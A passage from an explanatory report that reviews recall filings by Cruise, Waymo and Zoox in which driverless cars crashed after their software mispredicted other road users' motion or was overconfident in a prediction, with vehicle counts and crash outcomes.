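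The closest parallel to Tempe is in Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2022), which covered 80 vehicles. A Cruise car was turning left in San Francisco as another car approached at about 40 mph in a 25 mph zone, in a lane reserved for buses and right turns. The software predicted that the other driver would turn right into the Cruise car's path, so the Cruise car braked in the junction. The other driver went straight and hit it. NBC San Diego reported minor injuries. As in Tempe, the software inferred where a person was going from the lane they were in, and the person did not follow the lane's rules. Cruise stressed that this had happened once in more than 123,560 driverless left turns of this kind, and that the police considered the other driver most at fault.

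Old information can also mislead a predictor. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) describes a car that ran into the back of an articulated bus. The car had detected both halves of the bus before the rear half hid the front. The software assumed that the front was still moving forward and that the rear would follow, so the car braked too late when the bus slowed. Uber's software had made the opposite mistake of discarding an object's history too readily. Keeping that history helps only if the predictor becomes less certain as the information ages.

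Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) describes a pickup truck that a tow truck was pulling backwards through Phoenix, at an angle and partly in the next lane. A Waymo car mispredicted the pickup's motion and hit it. The tow truck drove on, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both collisions were at low relative speed and nobody was hurt. The recall covered 444 vehicles. Cars with the same software can all make the same mistake, whereas human drivers vary in how they interpret an odd sight, so an unusual situation that lasts several minutes can cause more than one crash.

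Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2024) covered 1,194 vehicles that could brake unexpectedly when a vehicle or cyclist came up fast behind them. The three possible causes were a wrong prediction of the path of the road user behind, reduced sensor precision at close range, and a wrong reaction to something ahead. Cruise identified eight collisions that may have been related, but filed the report without agreeing with NHTSA's conclusion.

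Only one of the five reports cites a prediction's confidence, as well as its content, as a cause. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) attributes the problem to an "inaccurately confident prediction" of another vehicle's behaviour at speeds above 40 mph. The problem affected 270 vehicles and could arise when another vehicle slowly approached from the side and stopped (NHTSA, 2025). A crash in Las Vegas in April 2025 led to the recall. An empty robotaxi had predicted that a car approaching its lane would keep going. heise online's *Amazon subsidiary Zoox recalls autonomous cabs after accident* reports that the robotaxi slowed and swerved right, while the car also braked and swerved. They collided, with minor damage and no injuries.
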